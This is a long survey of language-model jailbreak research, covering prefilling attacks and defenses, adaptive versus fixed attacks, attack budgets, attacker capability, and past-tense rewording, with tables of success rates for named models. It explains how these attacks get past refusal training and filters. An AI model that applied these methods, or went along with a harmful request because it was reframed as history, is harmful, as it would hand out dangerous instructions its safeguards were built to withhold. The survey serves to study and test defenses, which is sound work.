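If the problem is that models never see an answer turn from harm to refusal, the obvious remedy is to train them on such answers. Qi and colleagues built 256 training examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. They trained the model to produce the refusal after the first k tokens of the harmful answer. Half of the time k was 0, which is ordinary refusal training, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. In the latter case, the text switches to a refusal in the middle of a harmful sentence, which no human annotator would naturally write. To keep the model useful, they also trained it to reproduce its own earlier answers to harmless requests.

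The results for Llama-2-7B-Chat are below. The last row covers an attack that varies sampling settings, such as temperature, until the answer happens not to open with a refusal.

| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens prefilled | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 harmful tokens prefilled | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 harmful tokens prefilled | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 harmful tokens prefilled | 57.0% | 4.5% |
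| GCG suffix, same 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, same 330 requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The defense made the model slightly less useful. On a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, the share of answers that the judge preferred fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The defense was much weaker against GCG, which still succeeded on nearly a fifth of the requests. GCG's suffix stays in the prompt throughout the answer, so it may affect more than the opening. Because Meta's training pipeline was not public, Qi and colleagues could only add their examples to a model that Meta had already trained. They also expected that new attacks might get around the defense.

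Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested the remedy with much longer prefills. They fine-tuned a GPT model to write harmful answers, which averaged more than 3,500 tokens, and used the beginnings of those answers as prefills of various lengths. Models trained by Qi and colleagues' method refused only about 40% of the time after 500 tokens. On Gemma-2-9B the rate was between 47% and 61%, depending on the test set, compared with at most 1.3% for the unmodified model. The training made models more likely to refuse partway through an answer, even past the 100 tokens that its examples covered, but the effect weakened as the prefills got longer.

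The method's effect was also easy to undo. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, the refusal rate at 100 tokens fell from 90% to 10%. The method's effect on other attacks varied by model. On Llama-2, it made them less successful but increased overrefusal. On Gemma-2, the success rate of an attack that rewrites the prompt in natural language rose from 92% to 94%.

Zhang and colleagues proposed a defense that doesn't change the model's weights. Chat models use special tokens to mark where each turn begins, and refusal training teaches them to refuse immediately after the marker that opens their own turn. When the researchers inserted this marker in the middle of a harmful answer, the model often refused. Their system, Any-Depth Alignment, inserts the marker at intervals on a side branch, lets the model generate up to 20 tokens there, and stops the answer if those tokens contain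 a refusal. Otherwise it discards the branch and continues the answer. On AdvBench, Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token prefill, but more than 95% of the time with the inserted markers, even after 500 tokens.

In a variant of the system, a probe reads the model's activations at the inserted marker, without generating any text. The probe stopped at least 99.7% of the prefilled answers on Gemma-2-9B and rarely interrupted harmless ones. The refusals remain as shallow as before. The system works by repeatedly recreating the start of an answer, the one place where refusal training is strong. It suits a company that runs the model on its own servers, but a person who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

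Another approach changes the order of the training examples. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) applied direct preference optimization in three stages, from easy pairs of answers to hard ones. A pair counted as easy if the untrained model's answer was closer to the safe answer than to the unsafe one. After each stage, the current model replaced the frozen copy that the loss uses as its baseline.

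Compared with ordinary training on the same pairs, this reduced the success rate of prefilling from 41.6% to 29.1% on LLaMA-3-8B, from 60.0% to 23.5% on Qwen3-8B and from 34.2% to 15.3% on Yi-1.5-9B. Overrefusal stayed close to zero. Kumar and colleagues also measured how much training lowered the log-probability of each token in unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction was 3.3 with ordinary training and 9.0 with their method. A reduction of 3.3 divides a token's probability by about 27, so in these experiments even ordinary preference training had a considerable effect beyond the opening, though not enough to stop prefilling.

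The tests used three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, starting from versions stripped of their safety training. The figures therefore don't show how much the method would add to a developer's full safety training. Even the best of the three still gave harmful answers to about one prefilled request in seven.

### Anthropic withdraws prefilling

A company that serves its model through an interface can avoid the problem by not letting users write the start of the answer. Anthropic stopped allowing this with Claude Opus 4.6, launched on 5 February 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) state that the model does not support prefilling. The Chinese edition of the guide to the new version, Anthropic's *Claude 4.6 的新功能*, lists the removal among the changes that can break existing software, since a request with a prefilled answer now returns an error. The guide suggests alternatives,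 but neither document gives a reason for the removal.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* does give a reason, which is that newer models follow instructions well enough to make most uses of prefilling unnecessary. None of the three documents gives jailbreaks as a motive. But the guide lists getting past unnecessary refusals as one of the old uses. Anthropic now recommends a clear prompt for this instead, because Claude has become better at refusing only when it should. Developers who prefilled an answer to overcome a mistaken refusal used the same technique as attackers who wanted to overcome a justified one.

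The restriction applies to all Claude models from version 4.6 on. Earlier models still accept prefilled answers, and the guide counts one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, among the current models.

### Open models in 2026

The developer of an open model cannot block prefilling, because whoever runs the weights controls the text that the model continues. That person can also remove any separate filter that screens requests or answers, which leaves the model's own training as the only defense.

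In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (February 2026), Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, measured how well that defense holds. They tested 50 open models from six providers with 23 prefilling strategies. For each harmful request they prepared five versions of every strategy, for a total of 115 attempts per request. The main test set has 179 unambiguously harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

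Two safeguard models judged the answers, and an attempt counted as a success only if both rated the answer as clearly harmful. Neither model was shown the prefill, so the attacker's own words could not inflate the score. As a control, the researchers also sent each request 115 times without a prefill, because some models will produce a harmful answer if a request is simply repeated. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests this way.

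With all the strategies available, the success rate was close to 100% for nearly every model. Among the six large recent models that Struppek and colleagues highlight, Qwen3-Next Thinking was the most resistant, with a success rate of 75%. An attacker who used only the best strategy, with five attempts per request, still succeeded on 74% of the requests for GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS and the version of Qwen3-Next without extended reasoning. Kimi-K2-Thinking had been among the models most likely to refuse without a prefill, so how often a model refused direct requests did not predict how it would respond to prefilling.

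Within each family, larger models were about as vulnerable as smaller ones, except for the Qwen3-2507 Thinking models, where the larger ones were easier to attack. This is expected if prefilling exploits language models' general tendency to continue their own text, which doesn't go away in larger models.

Some of the large reasoning models resisted generic prefills, perhaps because they don't normally begin their responses that way. Struppek and colleagues had more success against these models with prefills that imitated how each one usually responds.

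## Why attacks must be fitted to the model

An adaptive attack is one that someone designs for the particular model or defense under test, such as a prefill that imitates one model's usual way of responding. For a fixed attack, a tester takes an attack from earlier work and applies it unchanged. This can be a list of old jailbreak prompts or a search algorithm such as GCG, run with its usual prompt and settings. GCG finds a new suffix for each model, but every prompt it produces is still a request followed by a string of tokens.

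### Lessons from image classifiers

The distinction comes from research on adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a classifier give the wrong label. Researchers proposed many defenses that others soon broke, often because the original tests had used only weak or fixed attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that the share of new defenses tested against adaptive attacks then rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They examined thirteen of these defenses, from leading conferences, and got around all of them.

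Most of the inventors of these defenses had tried adaptive attacks but had fitted them badly. One defense used a separate detector for each class of image to reject manipulated pictures. Its inventors' attack raised the detector scores for every incorrect class at once, although an attacker only has to fool the detector for the class the classifier picks. When Tramèr and colleagues targeted one class at a time, the defense's accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%. Their attacks used known techniques and were simpler than the ones they replaced.

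Tramèr and colleagues state as an informal theorem that, for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. For example, a filter could reject every prompt containing one published suffix and leave the model as easy to jailbreak as before with other prompts. The researchers therefore regard tests against earlier attacks as no more than a sanity check.

### Three cases from 2024

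Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, trained a language model to resist GCG. Their method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), starts from the base version of Mistral 7B and keeps a pool of 180 adversarial prompts. At each of 500 training steps, it takes eight prompts from the pool, improves them with five steps of GCG against the current model, and then adjusts the model. For a prompt x, the main part of the loss is

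−log(1 − p(agreeing answer | x)) − log p(refusal | x)

The first term is 0.69 when the agreeing answer has a 50% probability and 0.01 when it has a 1% probability. The second term rewards a fixed refusal. GCG keeps changing the prompts as the model changes, so the model can't succeed by memorizing a list of strings.

GCG then succeeded only 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model. But Mazeika and colleagues noticed that the training helped less against attacks unlike GCG. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which a second language model rewrites the request and pursues the most promising versions, still worked 61% of the time.

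Andriushchenko and colleagues' standard template worked on only 8% of the requests against this model, and on 12% with random search and self-transfer. R2D2 had trained the model to refuse prompts of that form. The researchers then wrote a prompt of a different form, which included an example of harmful behavior for the model to imitate. It succeeded on 90% of the requests without search and on 100% with it. The new prompt was less effective on Llama-2-Chat, so it succeeded here because it suited a weakness of this model, not simply because it was a stronger attack.

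The standard template failed on every request to GPT-4o, and adding random search helped little. A rewritten template, split between the system prompt and the user's message, worked on 72% of the requests, and adding random search and self-transfer raised this to 100%. The standard template had worked on 28% of the requests to the older GPT-4 Turbo, so a tester who used only that template on both models would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI had fixed the problem.

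The Claude models varied even more. The GPT-4 suffix that failed on Claude 3 Opus also failed on Claude 2.1. But with repeated attempts, it succeeded on every request for Claude 2.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet, and on 96% of requests for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Release date does not explain these differences, because Claude 2.1 came out after 2.0 and before 3 Sonnet.

| Model | Attack carried over | Success | Attack fitted to the model | Success |
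|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | Standard template with search | 12% | Prompt with an example to imitate | 90% |
| GPT-4o | Standard template | 0% | Rewritten template | 72% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Suffix from GPT-4 | 0% | Prefilling | 100% |

Some attacks work without being fitted to the model. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, ran eleven attacks on five models with up to 100 queries per request. ReNeLLM, which has a language model rewrite the request and embed it in another task, succeeded on at least 97% of the requests for every model. The success rate of Rainbow Teaming, another automated method, ranged from 98% on one model to zero on another. A tester can't know in advance whether an attack will need fitting.

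### What a low score proves

Let S(a) be the success rate of attack a on some model, and let A be the set of attacks in a test. The developer wants to know the highest S(a) over all the attacks that someone might use. The test gives only the highest S(a) within A, and

max of S(a) over A ≤ max of S(a) over all attacks.

A test therefore sets a lower limit on a model's weakness. For GPT-4o, that limit was 0% with the standard template and 100% with the fitted attack. A high attack success rate is good evidence of weakness, but a model can have a low rate without being robust. A low rate is even less informative if the developer has trained the model on the test's attacks or similar ones, because it may then show only that the developer patched them. Andriushchenko and colleagues warn that even a large collection of fixed attacks like HarmBench's can make models look much more robust than they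 are.

Old jailbreaks do become less effective. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), a fixed set of human-written prompts succeeded on up to 100% of the requests for Qwen3-8B but on only 8% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The paper's method, which evolves simulated conversations, did better than the fixed prompts on every model tested.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) found a similar gap in much stronger models. Franco disguised 7,826 harmful requests in six fixed ways, such as encoding them, and sent all the versions to Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Only 80 attempts succeeded against Opus and 17 against Fable, so the disguises broke at most 1.0% and 0.2% of the requests. TAP, which Franco calls adaptive because it responds to the target's refusals, broke 8.5% and 5.0%. Franco counted a success only if at least four of five judge models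 agreed, so lenient judging is unlikely to explain these results. Nobody designed TAP for Claude, so by the stricter standard of Tramèr and colleagues, its rates are lower limits too.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence. The team broke 12 published defenses, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that a model reads for its user. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the original tests had found rates near zero for the majority. Nasr and colleagues attribute those low rates to weak testing, which reused fixed lists of prompts or ran standard algorithms with little computation. They instead chose the kind of attack that seemed most promising for each defense and tuned it. They tested each defense on its own benchmark, so the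 results can't be used to rank the defenses.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that an experiment can never prove a defense robust. The best evidence it can provide is that people tried hard to break the defense and failed. Such an attempt still needs people. On a selected set of cases, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 participants in a public contest collectively broke them all. But AI agents that improve attack algorithms, like the one in *Claudini*, can now automate some of the work that Tramèr and colleagues thought only people could do.

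### Budget and access

If attackers may adapt without limit, every defense seems bound to fail, because a language model gives almost any answer some probability above zero and unlimited attempts would eventually produce a harmful one. The test would then no longer distinguish good defenses from bad ones.

Nasr and colleagues accept part of this. They assumed an attacker with large computing resources and asked whether each defense could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They consider this normal in security research. Ciphers also depend on the attacker's limited computing power, but breaking a good one would take more than any existing technology can deliver. A defense that falls after a day on a cluster of graphics processors offers no comparable protection. Their argument is a fair reply to a developer who claims that a defense is secure, but it is less useful to someone choosing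 between two imperfect defenses because it ignores how hard each is to break.

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how much effort an attack takes. They borrow from computer security the idea of a work factor, the effort an attacker needs to break a system. If one model complies on the first attempt and another only on the tenth, a test that allows ten attempts gives both the same success rate of 100%. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore count the arithmetic operations an attack needs, including those of any helper models, to succeed on half of the requests.

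For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, GCG needed about 400 trillion operations per request, while a set of ready-made templates needed about 23 trillion. A developer who tested only GCG would have overestimated the computation needed for an attack by a factor of more than 17. An attacker will use the attack that needs the least computation, so the work factor also depends on which attacks the tester tries.

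Safety training can make a model more resistant to one attack and more vulnerable to another. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training, allowing ten queries per request. With the extra training, the success rate of PAIR, in which another model rewrites the prompt after each refusal, fell from 98% to 75%, while GCG's rose from 36% to 67%.

Measuring an attack by the compute it uses also leaves out the work of designing it. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that a table of ready-made jailbreaks would count as using no compute, and gives the EPFL attack as an example of a method whose prepared prompts and suffixes hide the effort behind it. The template for GPT-4o took human effort to rewrite, but anyone could then reuse it without repeating that work.

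For closed models, outsiders can't calculate the number of operations. He et al. count queries to the target instead, because providers limit these and watch for abuse. The query budget can change which attack looks better. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of the requests within five queries, compared with 43.5% for a method that sends random variations of a prompt. Within 100 queries, the random variations did better, succeeding on 96.0% compared with 91.5% for TAP.

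An attacker's access to the model matters as much as their budget. On GPT-4o, the rewritten template reached a 72% success rate using only the model's text output, but the search that raised the rate to 100% needed log-probabilities. The 100% rate on Claude 3 Opus depended on an interface that accepted prefilled answers, so it applies to the model with that interface. A useful claim of robustness would therefore specify both access and budget, for example that attackers who knew the design and saw only text succeeded on 5% of the requests within 100 queries per request.

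### When the target is more capable than the attacker

The attacker's own ability also limits how well an attack works. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target models. The work came mainly from the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, and Andriushchenko, then still at EPFL, was one of its two supervisors. The attackers were 22 open models fine-tuned to remove their refusals, and the 29 targets included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The attackers used four methods, including PAIR and TAP, and all four rely on persuasive or misleading ordinary language. Each attack had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 requests, and the analysis used the best of the four methods for each pair.

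Panfilov and colleagues measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. With a for the attacker's score, t for the target's, and logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), they defined the capability gap as

gap = logit(a) − logit(t)

and found that the success rate S roughly follows a straight line on the same scale. The median line across targets is

logit(S) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

An attacker that scores 80% should then succeed on about 68% of requests against a target that scores 62%. The predicted rate is 31% if the two are equally capable and 9% if they swap roles. The measured rates fell slowly as targets approached the level of the strongest attacker and quickly once they passed it. From this, Panfilov and colleagues predict that human attackers will become less effective as models overtake them.

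The low success rates in Franco's tests fit this pattern, because the attackers were open models of about 30 billion parameters and the targets were far more capable. A change of attacker may also explain part of why Fable 5.1 looked weaker than its predecessor, Fable 5. Across two kinds of attack, 8.2% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and 2.7% against Fable 5, but Franco used a newer attacker model for Fable 5.1.

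Simple attacks may keep working on stronger models. Panfilov and colleagues tested only attacks in which one model tries to persuade another, whereas random search looks for a string of tokens that makes the target comply. Four of their targets, the three Llama-2 chat models and Llama-3-8B, were much more robust than the study's capability curve predicted. Andriushchenko and colleagues had broken the same four models on 100% of the requests with random search and self-transfer. The two studies used different requests and judges, but they suggest that resistance to persuasion did not protect these models against random search.

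Evidence on whether larger models are harder to attack is mixed. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that GCG took 20 times as much effort on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as on the half-billion-parameter version, but templates took only 2.8 times as much. Mazeika and colleagues found no link between size and robustness within six model families, but large differences between families, which suggests that training matters more. This doesn't contradict the Tübingen study, because size and capability are different. But more capable models have often also had newer safety training, and a correlation across released models can't separate the effects of the two.

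A weak attacker model may also improve with training. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, since updated) describes attackers with only a billion parameters that succeed against much larger models after reinforcement learning. Panfilov and colleagues concede that their measure might miss such specialized attackers, but note that attackers trained on one target often do poorly on newer ones.

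An attacker also doesn't need much ability to copy a trick that someone else has found. Panfilov and colleagues give the example of putting a request in the past tense. Automated attacks don't tend to find this trick on their own, but it worked on many models once a person had discovered it.

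## Asking in the past tense

Putting a request in the past tense requires no search and no control over how the model's answer begins. A good answer to "How did people prune apple trees?" explains how to prune one, just as a good answer to "How do I prune an apple tree?" does. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that many models refused direct harmful requests but answered them when they were rephrased as questions about the past.

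An earlier attack, Crescendo, sometimes used the past tense in its last step. It starts with harmless questions on a subject and works up to the harmful one over several turns. Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that the past-tense question often worked without the earlier turns.

### Twenty rewordings of each request

The experiment used the 100 harmful requests of JailbreakBench. GPT-3.5 Turbo, guided by three examples, rewrote each request as a question in the past tense. The researchers sent this question to the target model and had GPT-4 judge the answer. They made up to 20 attempts per request and counted the attack as successful if any answer earned the judge's top score. GPT-3.5 Turbo and the target model ran at a temperature of 1, so the question's wording and the answer varied between attempts.

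Unlike random search, this method optimizes nothing, and no attempt uses the result of an earlier one. The researchers also left out known tricks, such as telling the model to begin with a word of agreement, because they wanted to expose a gap in generalization rather than build the strongest attack. They saw little point in using a better rewriting model for such a simple task.

The table shows the success rates with GPT-4 as judge. The figures are now history, since newer models have replaced all ten of these.

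| Model | Direct request | Past tense, 20 attempts | Future tense, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 45% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |

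On GPT-4o, the past tense worked for 57% of the requests at the first attempt. This is the fairest figure to compare with the 1% for direct requests, because it doesn't depend on repetition. If every attempt on every request had the same 57% chance of success, five attempts would succeed on more than 98% of the requests. The actual rate after 20 attempts was 88%, and on many models the rate began to level off after about ten. The chance of success must therefore have varied a great deal between requests, with many succeeding almost at once and a few failing under every rewording.

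Llama-3 8B resisted best, but it was also the only model that the researchers ran with a safety prompt, which Meta had written for Llama 2. The results don't separate the effect of that prompt from that of the model's training. R2D2 did worst, although its developers had trained it to resist GCG. It complied with 23% of the requests even when they were asked directly, and its training against optimized strings of tokens evidently did little to prepare it for an ordinary question.

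A comparison with GCG shows that a newer model can be better at resisting an old attack but not a new one. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested GCG suffixes that other researchers had optimized on Vicuna on two OpenAI models, with Llama-3 70B as judge. The suffixes worked on 47% of the requests for GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% for the newer GPT-4o. Putting the requests in the past tense worked on 47% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% for GPT-4o, according to the same judge.

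The researchers also ran the attack on GPT-4o with the 50 AdvBench requests from their earlier work, allowing 100 attempts. It succeeded on all 50, as the rewritten template had with random search and self-transfer. The past-tense attack did not require log-probabilities or tailoring to the model.

### Where the method fails

For most models, the success rate was close to 100% on requests about hacking, economic harm, fraud and government decisions. It was consistently lower on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in these last three categories contain more conspicuous words, which alone often trigger a refusal in any tense.

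They also noticed that the method struggled with very specific requests, such as one for a poem that glorifies a particular event, and did well on requests for general knowledge. This may be because the past tense can change what a helpful answer contains. "Write a birthday poem for my sister" becomes "How did people write birthday poems for their sisters?", and a helpful answer to that question would describe such poems, not provide one. The apple-tree question still gets a usable answer in the past tense, because an account of how people pruned trees is also a set of instructions. Many requests about harassment and disinformation ask for a finished piece of writing, which may partly explain the lower rates there, along with the conspicuous words.

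### How much depends on the tense

JailbreakBench requests are mostly commands. GPT-3.5 Turbo not only put them in the past tense but also turned them into questions, usually about what people in general had done. To test whether the past tense mattered, Andriushchenko and Flammarion repeated the experiment with questions about the future.

Future-tense rewordings worked less well than past-tense ones on every model, but they still did much better than direct requests on all models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On GPT-4o, the future tense raised the success rate from 1% to 61%, and the past tense raised it to 88%. More than two-thirds of the total increase therefore came with changes that both rewordings share, such as the question form and the 20 attempts. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the future tense reached only 5% and the past tense 53%, so the past tense accounts for nearly all of the increase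 on that model. On R2D2, the choice of tense made almost no difference.

The experiment lacked a third set of questions, about what people do in the present, which would have better isolated the effect of tense. Without it, the results don't show how far GPT-4o would have complied with a question that merely sounded general. The future-tense questions are also hard to check, because the paper's appendix repeats the past-tense instructions where the future-tense ones should be.

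Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer two hypotheses for the difference between past-tense and future-tense requests. Refusal training data may contain more harmful requests about the future or hypothetical events, or models may interpret a question about the future as a sign of a plan and one about the past as harmless history. The researchers tested neither hypothesis directly. The first fits fairly well with the large differences between models, since each developer has its own training data, and with the finding that fine-tuning on past-tense refusals removes the weakness. But both observations are also compatible with the second, because a model could have learned from its data to treat history as harmless.

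### Reasoning models and their filters

Rewording in the past tense worked on 84% of the requests for o1-mini and 78% for o1-preview, about as often as on the GPT-4o models. The two o1 models were OpenAI's first reasoning models, and they had seemed likely to do better because OpenAI had trained them to reason about its usage policies before answering.

OpenAI showed users a summary of the reasoning. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed that in successful attacks, the summary showed the model acknowledging that the request might be harmful, but often answering anyway because the question was about history. It sometimes gave more detail than it should have. This is some evidence for the second hypothesis, at least for these two models, because the model had considered the possible harm but given too much weight to the historical framing. The evidence isn't conclusive, though, because a summary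 may leave out part of the actual reasoning.

Input filters also blocked some requests before the o1 models could answer. They blocked 78% of direct requests on average, but only 27% of past-tense ones, even though the researchers had no access to the filters and hadn't tried to get around them. Part of the o1 models' strong performance on direct requests may be due to these filters. But the filters and the models were both weaker against past-tense requests, and a second layer of defense adds less protection when it fails on the same inputs as the first.

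The answers from the o1 models were often less useful than the success rates suggest. Andriushchenko and Flammarion describe many of them as "dual-use". For example, the model might give general advice on how to write an article instead of the article itself, or describe a process without a full recipe. Some of these answers did not meet the definition of a jailbreak in OpenAI's policy document, the Model Spec. The researchers conclude that reasoning made the answers less informative without making refusals much more common.

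### Whether a question about the past deserves an answer

These results count as failures only if the model should have refused. Historians, novelists and students have good reasons to ask how people committed crimes or built weapons, and they can find the answers in any library. If a model should answer such questions, the success rates measure only a reasonable difference in how it treats two different questions.

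The judging criterion partly answers this objection, because the judge compares the answer with the original request, not with the past-tense question. GPT-4's instructions reserve the top score for answers that fully violate safety guidelines and deal comprehensively with the original task, and they exclude legitimate responses. A general history of a crime should therefore count as a failed attack. The Llama-3 judge is stricter, and its instructions also require specific harmful details. It still counted the attack as successful for 65% of the requests to GPT-4o, though only 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

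A developer who trains a model to refuse a request for instructions presumably considers the instructions dangerous, and they are no less dangerous when the question is in the past tense. The methods would seldom have been out of date, because the examples that GPT-3.5 Turbo received placed the events in recent years. If the model is allowed to give the full instructions to anyone who asks about the past, refusing the direct request protects very little, because the asker can get them by rephrasing the request in the past tense.

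Wording can be evidence of intent. Among ordinary users, someone who asks how people used to commit a fraud is probably less likely to be planning one than someone who asks for a plan, which is a good reason not to refuse every question about past crimes. But attackers choose their wording for how it looks. Because wording is so easy to fake, a model can't rely much on it when the information could do serious harm.

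The objection is therefore strongest where the answer was general and the judge too generous, as with many of the o1 answers, and weak where the answer supplied instructions that the model had just refused to give. The mistake in those clear cases was the level of detail, not the decision to talk about the past. A model can discuss the history of a crime, its effects and how the authorities responded without giving details that would help someone repeat it.

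### A graded scale

A scale measures the usefulness of answers better than a count of successes does. In *LJ-Bench*, Tseng, Li and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to score answers from 1 to 5. A refusal or a useless answer gets 1, minor information without specifics gets 2, and highly detailed harmful information gets 5. Their benchmark has 630 handwritten questions on 76 types of crime, mostly taken from California law, and they tried the past tense on 16 models.

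The past tense raised scores far less here than the 2024 results would suggest. On GPT-4o, the average score was 1.1 for both the original questions and the past-tense versions. The average rose from 1.0 to 1.7 on o1, from 1.0 to 1.8 on o3-mini, from 1.1 to 1.8 on GPT-4o mini and from 1.2 to 2.1 on Llama-3.1-8B. The highest past-tense average was 2.7, for Gemini 1.0 Pro with a permissive filter setting, up from 1.7. The average fell slightly on Mixtral-8x7B, which already answered many of the original questions.

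GPT-4o's result is the hardest to reconcile with the earlier experiment. Tseng and colleagues averaged scores over three runs, whereas Andriushchenko and Flammarion counted the best of 20 attempts. That difference can't fully explain the gap, because if 57% of single attempts had scored 5 and the rest 1, the average would have been about 3.3. The automated attack PAIR still averaged 4.2 on GPT-4o, so the model had not become safe in general. OpenAI may have changed the model between the experiments, which also used different judges.

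The prompts differed too, and this may matter most. LJ-Bench prompts are longer and more specific than those in JailbreakBench, and the past tense had already worked poorly on specific requests. Most are also already questions, so putting them in the past tense changes little else, whereas the 2024 rewriting also turned commands into questions. If much of the earlier increase came from the question form, we would expect the small effect seen on GPT-4o.

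Gemma-2B, the smallest model, often complied when questions were put in the past tense, but its answers seldom contained much that would help a criminal. The share of its answers that scored 1 fell from 92.4% on the original questions to 62.9% in the past tense, the lowest share for any of the six attacks that Tseng and colleagues tried on it in their main experiment. But its average score was only 1.5, so the answers that scored above 1 must have averaged about 2.3, which is close to the score described as minor information without specifics.

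Tseng and colleagues assume that everyone who asks one of their questions means to cause harm. They recognize that people also ask about crime for academic, legal or educational reasons, and they advise developers not to turn this assumption into a policy for real users. The assumption suits a stress test, but it also means that a score above 1 doesn't by itself show that a model should have refused.

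### Newer models and image generators

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) tested how the tense of a request affects models from late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. The past tense was the most effective jailbreak in the study, succeeding 84.4% of the time overall. For GPT-5.1, the share of safe answers fell from 45.8% in the present tense to 15.8% in the past. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share was about 44% in the present tense, 18.3% in the past and 66.7% in the future.

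Those present-tense figures are strikingly low. The 2024 models almost never complied with JailbreakBench's direct requests, so the later study must have used very different prompts or a very different standard of safety, and the two sets of rates aren't comparable. The order of the tenses is more informative. In both studies, past-tense questions were riskier than future-tense ones. But in the 2024 study, every model was more likely to comply with a future-tense question than with a direct request, while in the 2025 study, models were safer with the future tense than with the present. The effect of the future tense seems to depend on the form of the present-tense prompt it is compared with.

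Past-tense requests can also jailbreak models that generate images. In *A Simple Adaptive Past-Tense Attack for Jailbreaking Multimodal*, Mukhopadhyay (2026) had GPT-3.5 Turbo put the 100 JailbreakBench requests in the past tense and sent them to three image generators. Two annotators checked the rewritten requests and revised 14, which suggests that automatic rewriting sometimes loses the point of a request.

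Mukhopadhyay's own method, PAST2HARM, adapts each new prompt to the model's last response. If the model refuses, the next prompt gives the request a stronger historical setting. If it complies, the next prompt asks for something more extreme. The success rates within eight steps, with GPT-4o as judge, were as follows.

| Image generator | Past tense | PAST2HARM | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 71% | 88% | 40% |
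| Gemini Nano Banana Pro | 57% | 69% | 30% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 41% | 56% | 20% |

The paper's abstract gives higher rates for PAST2HARM (100%, 83% and 67%) than the table does, so the exact figures deserve little trust. The abstract and the table rank the three models in the same order. GPT-Image-2, which screens both prompts and finished images, was the hardest to attack. Stable Diffusion XL, which Mukhopadhyay describes as relying mainly on a check of the finished image, was the easiest. The past tense worked better than the future tense on all three, as it had with text. The table doesn't include direct requests, so it doesn't show how much either tense raised the success rate.

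In a further test by Mukhopadhyay, a simple program that only changed the verbs to the past tense did substantially worse than a language model that rewrote the whole request. The past tense seems to help most when the whole question reads like a natural question about history.

As the prompts pushed for more extreme images, average severity on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from 0.41 at the first step to 0.71 at the sixth, then fell to 0.56 by the tenth. One series of prompts for a campaign that mocked overweight people ended with images that promoted respect for all bodies.

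Published tests of the past tense on text models appear to stop with the models of late 2025. The nearest evidence on later models comes from Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, which included Persuasive Adversarial Prompts. This attack also rewords a request in ordinary language without feedback from the target, but it uses persuasion, such as appeals to authority, instead of changing the tense. With one attempt per request, it succeeded on 3.0% of requests to Claude Opus 4.8, 0.4% to Claude Fable 5 and 7.6% to Claude Fable 5.1. These rates are far below the past tense's 57% on GPT-4o at the first attempt, although the requests and judges were different.

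A model that resists persuasion can still be vulnerable to a change of tense. In the LJ-Bench tests, o3-mini was more vulnerable to the past tense (average score 1.8) than to persuasive rewording (1.5), even though the persuasion score counted only the best of five versions. A model that resists an attack on average can also be vulnerable to it on particular topics. Persuasive rewording succeeded on 45.6% of the requests about psychological manipulation for Fable 5.1, about six times its overall rate on that model.

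## Natural questions related to a refused one

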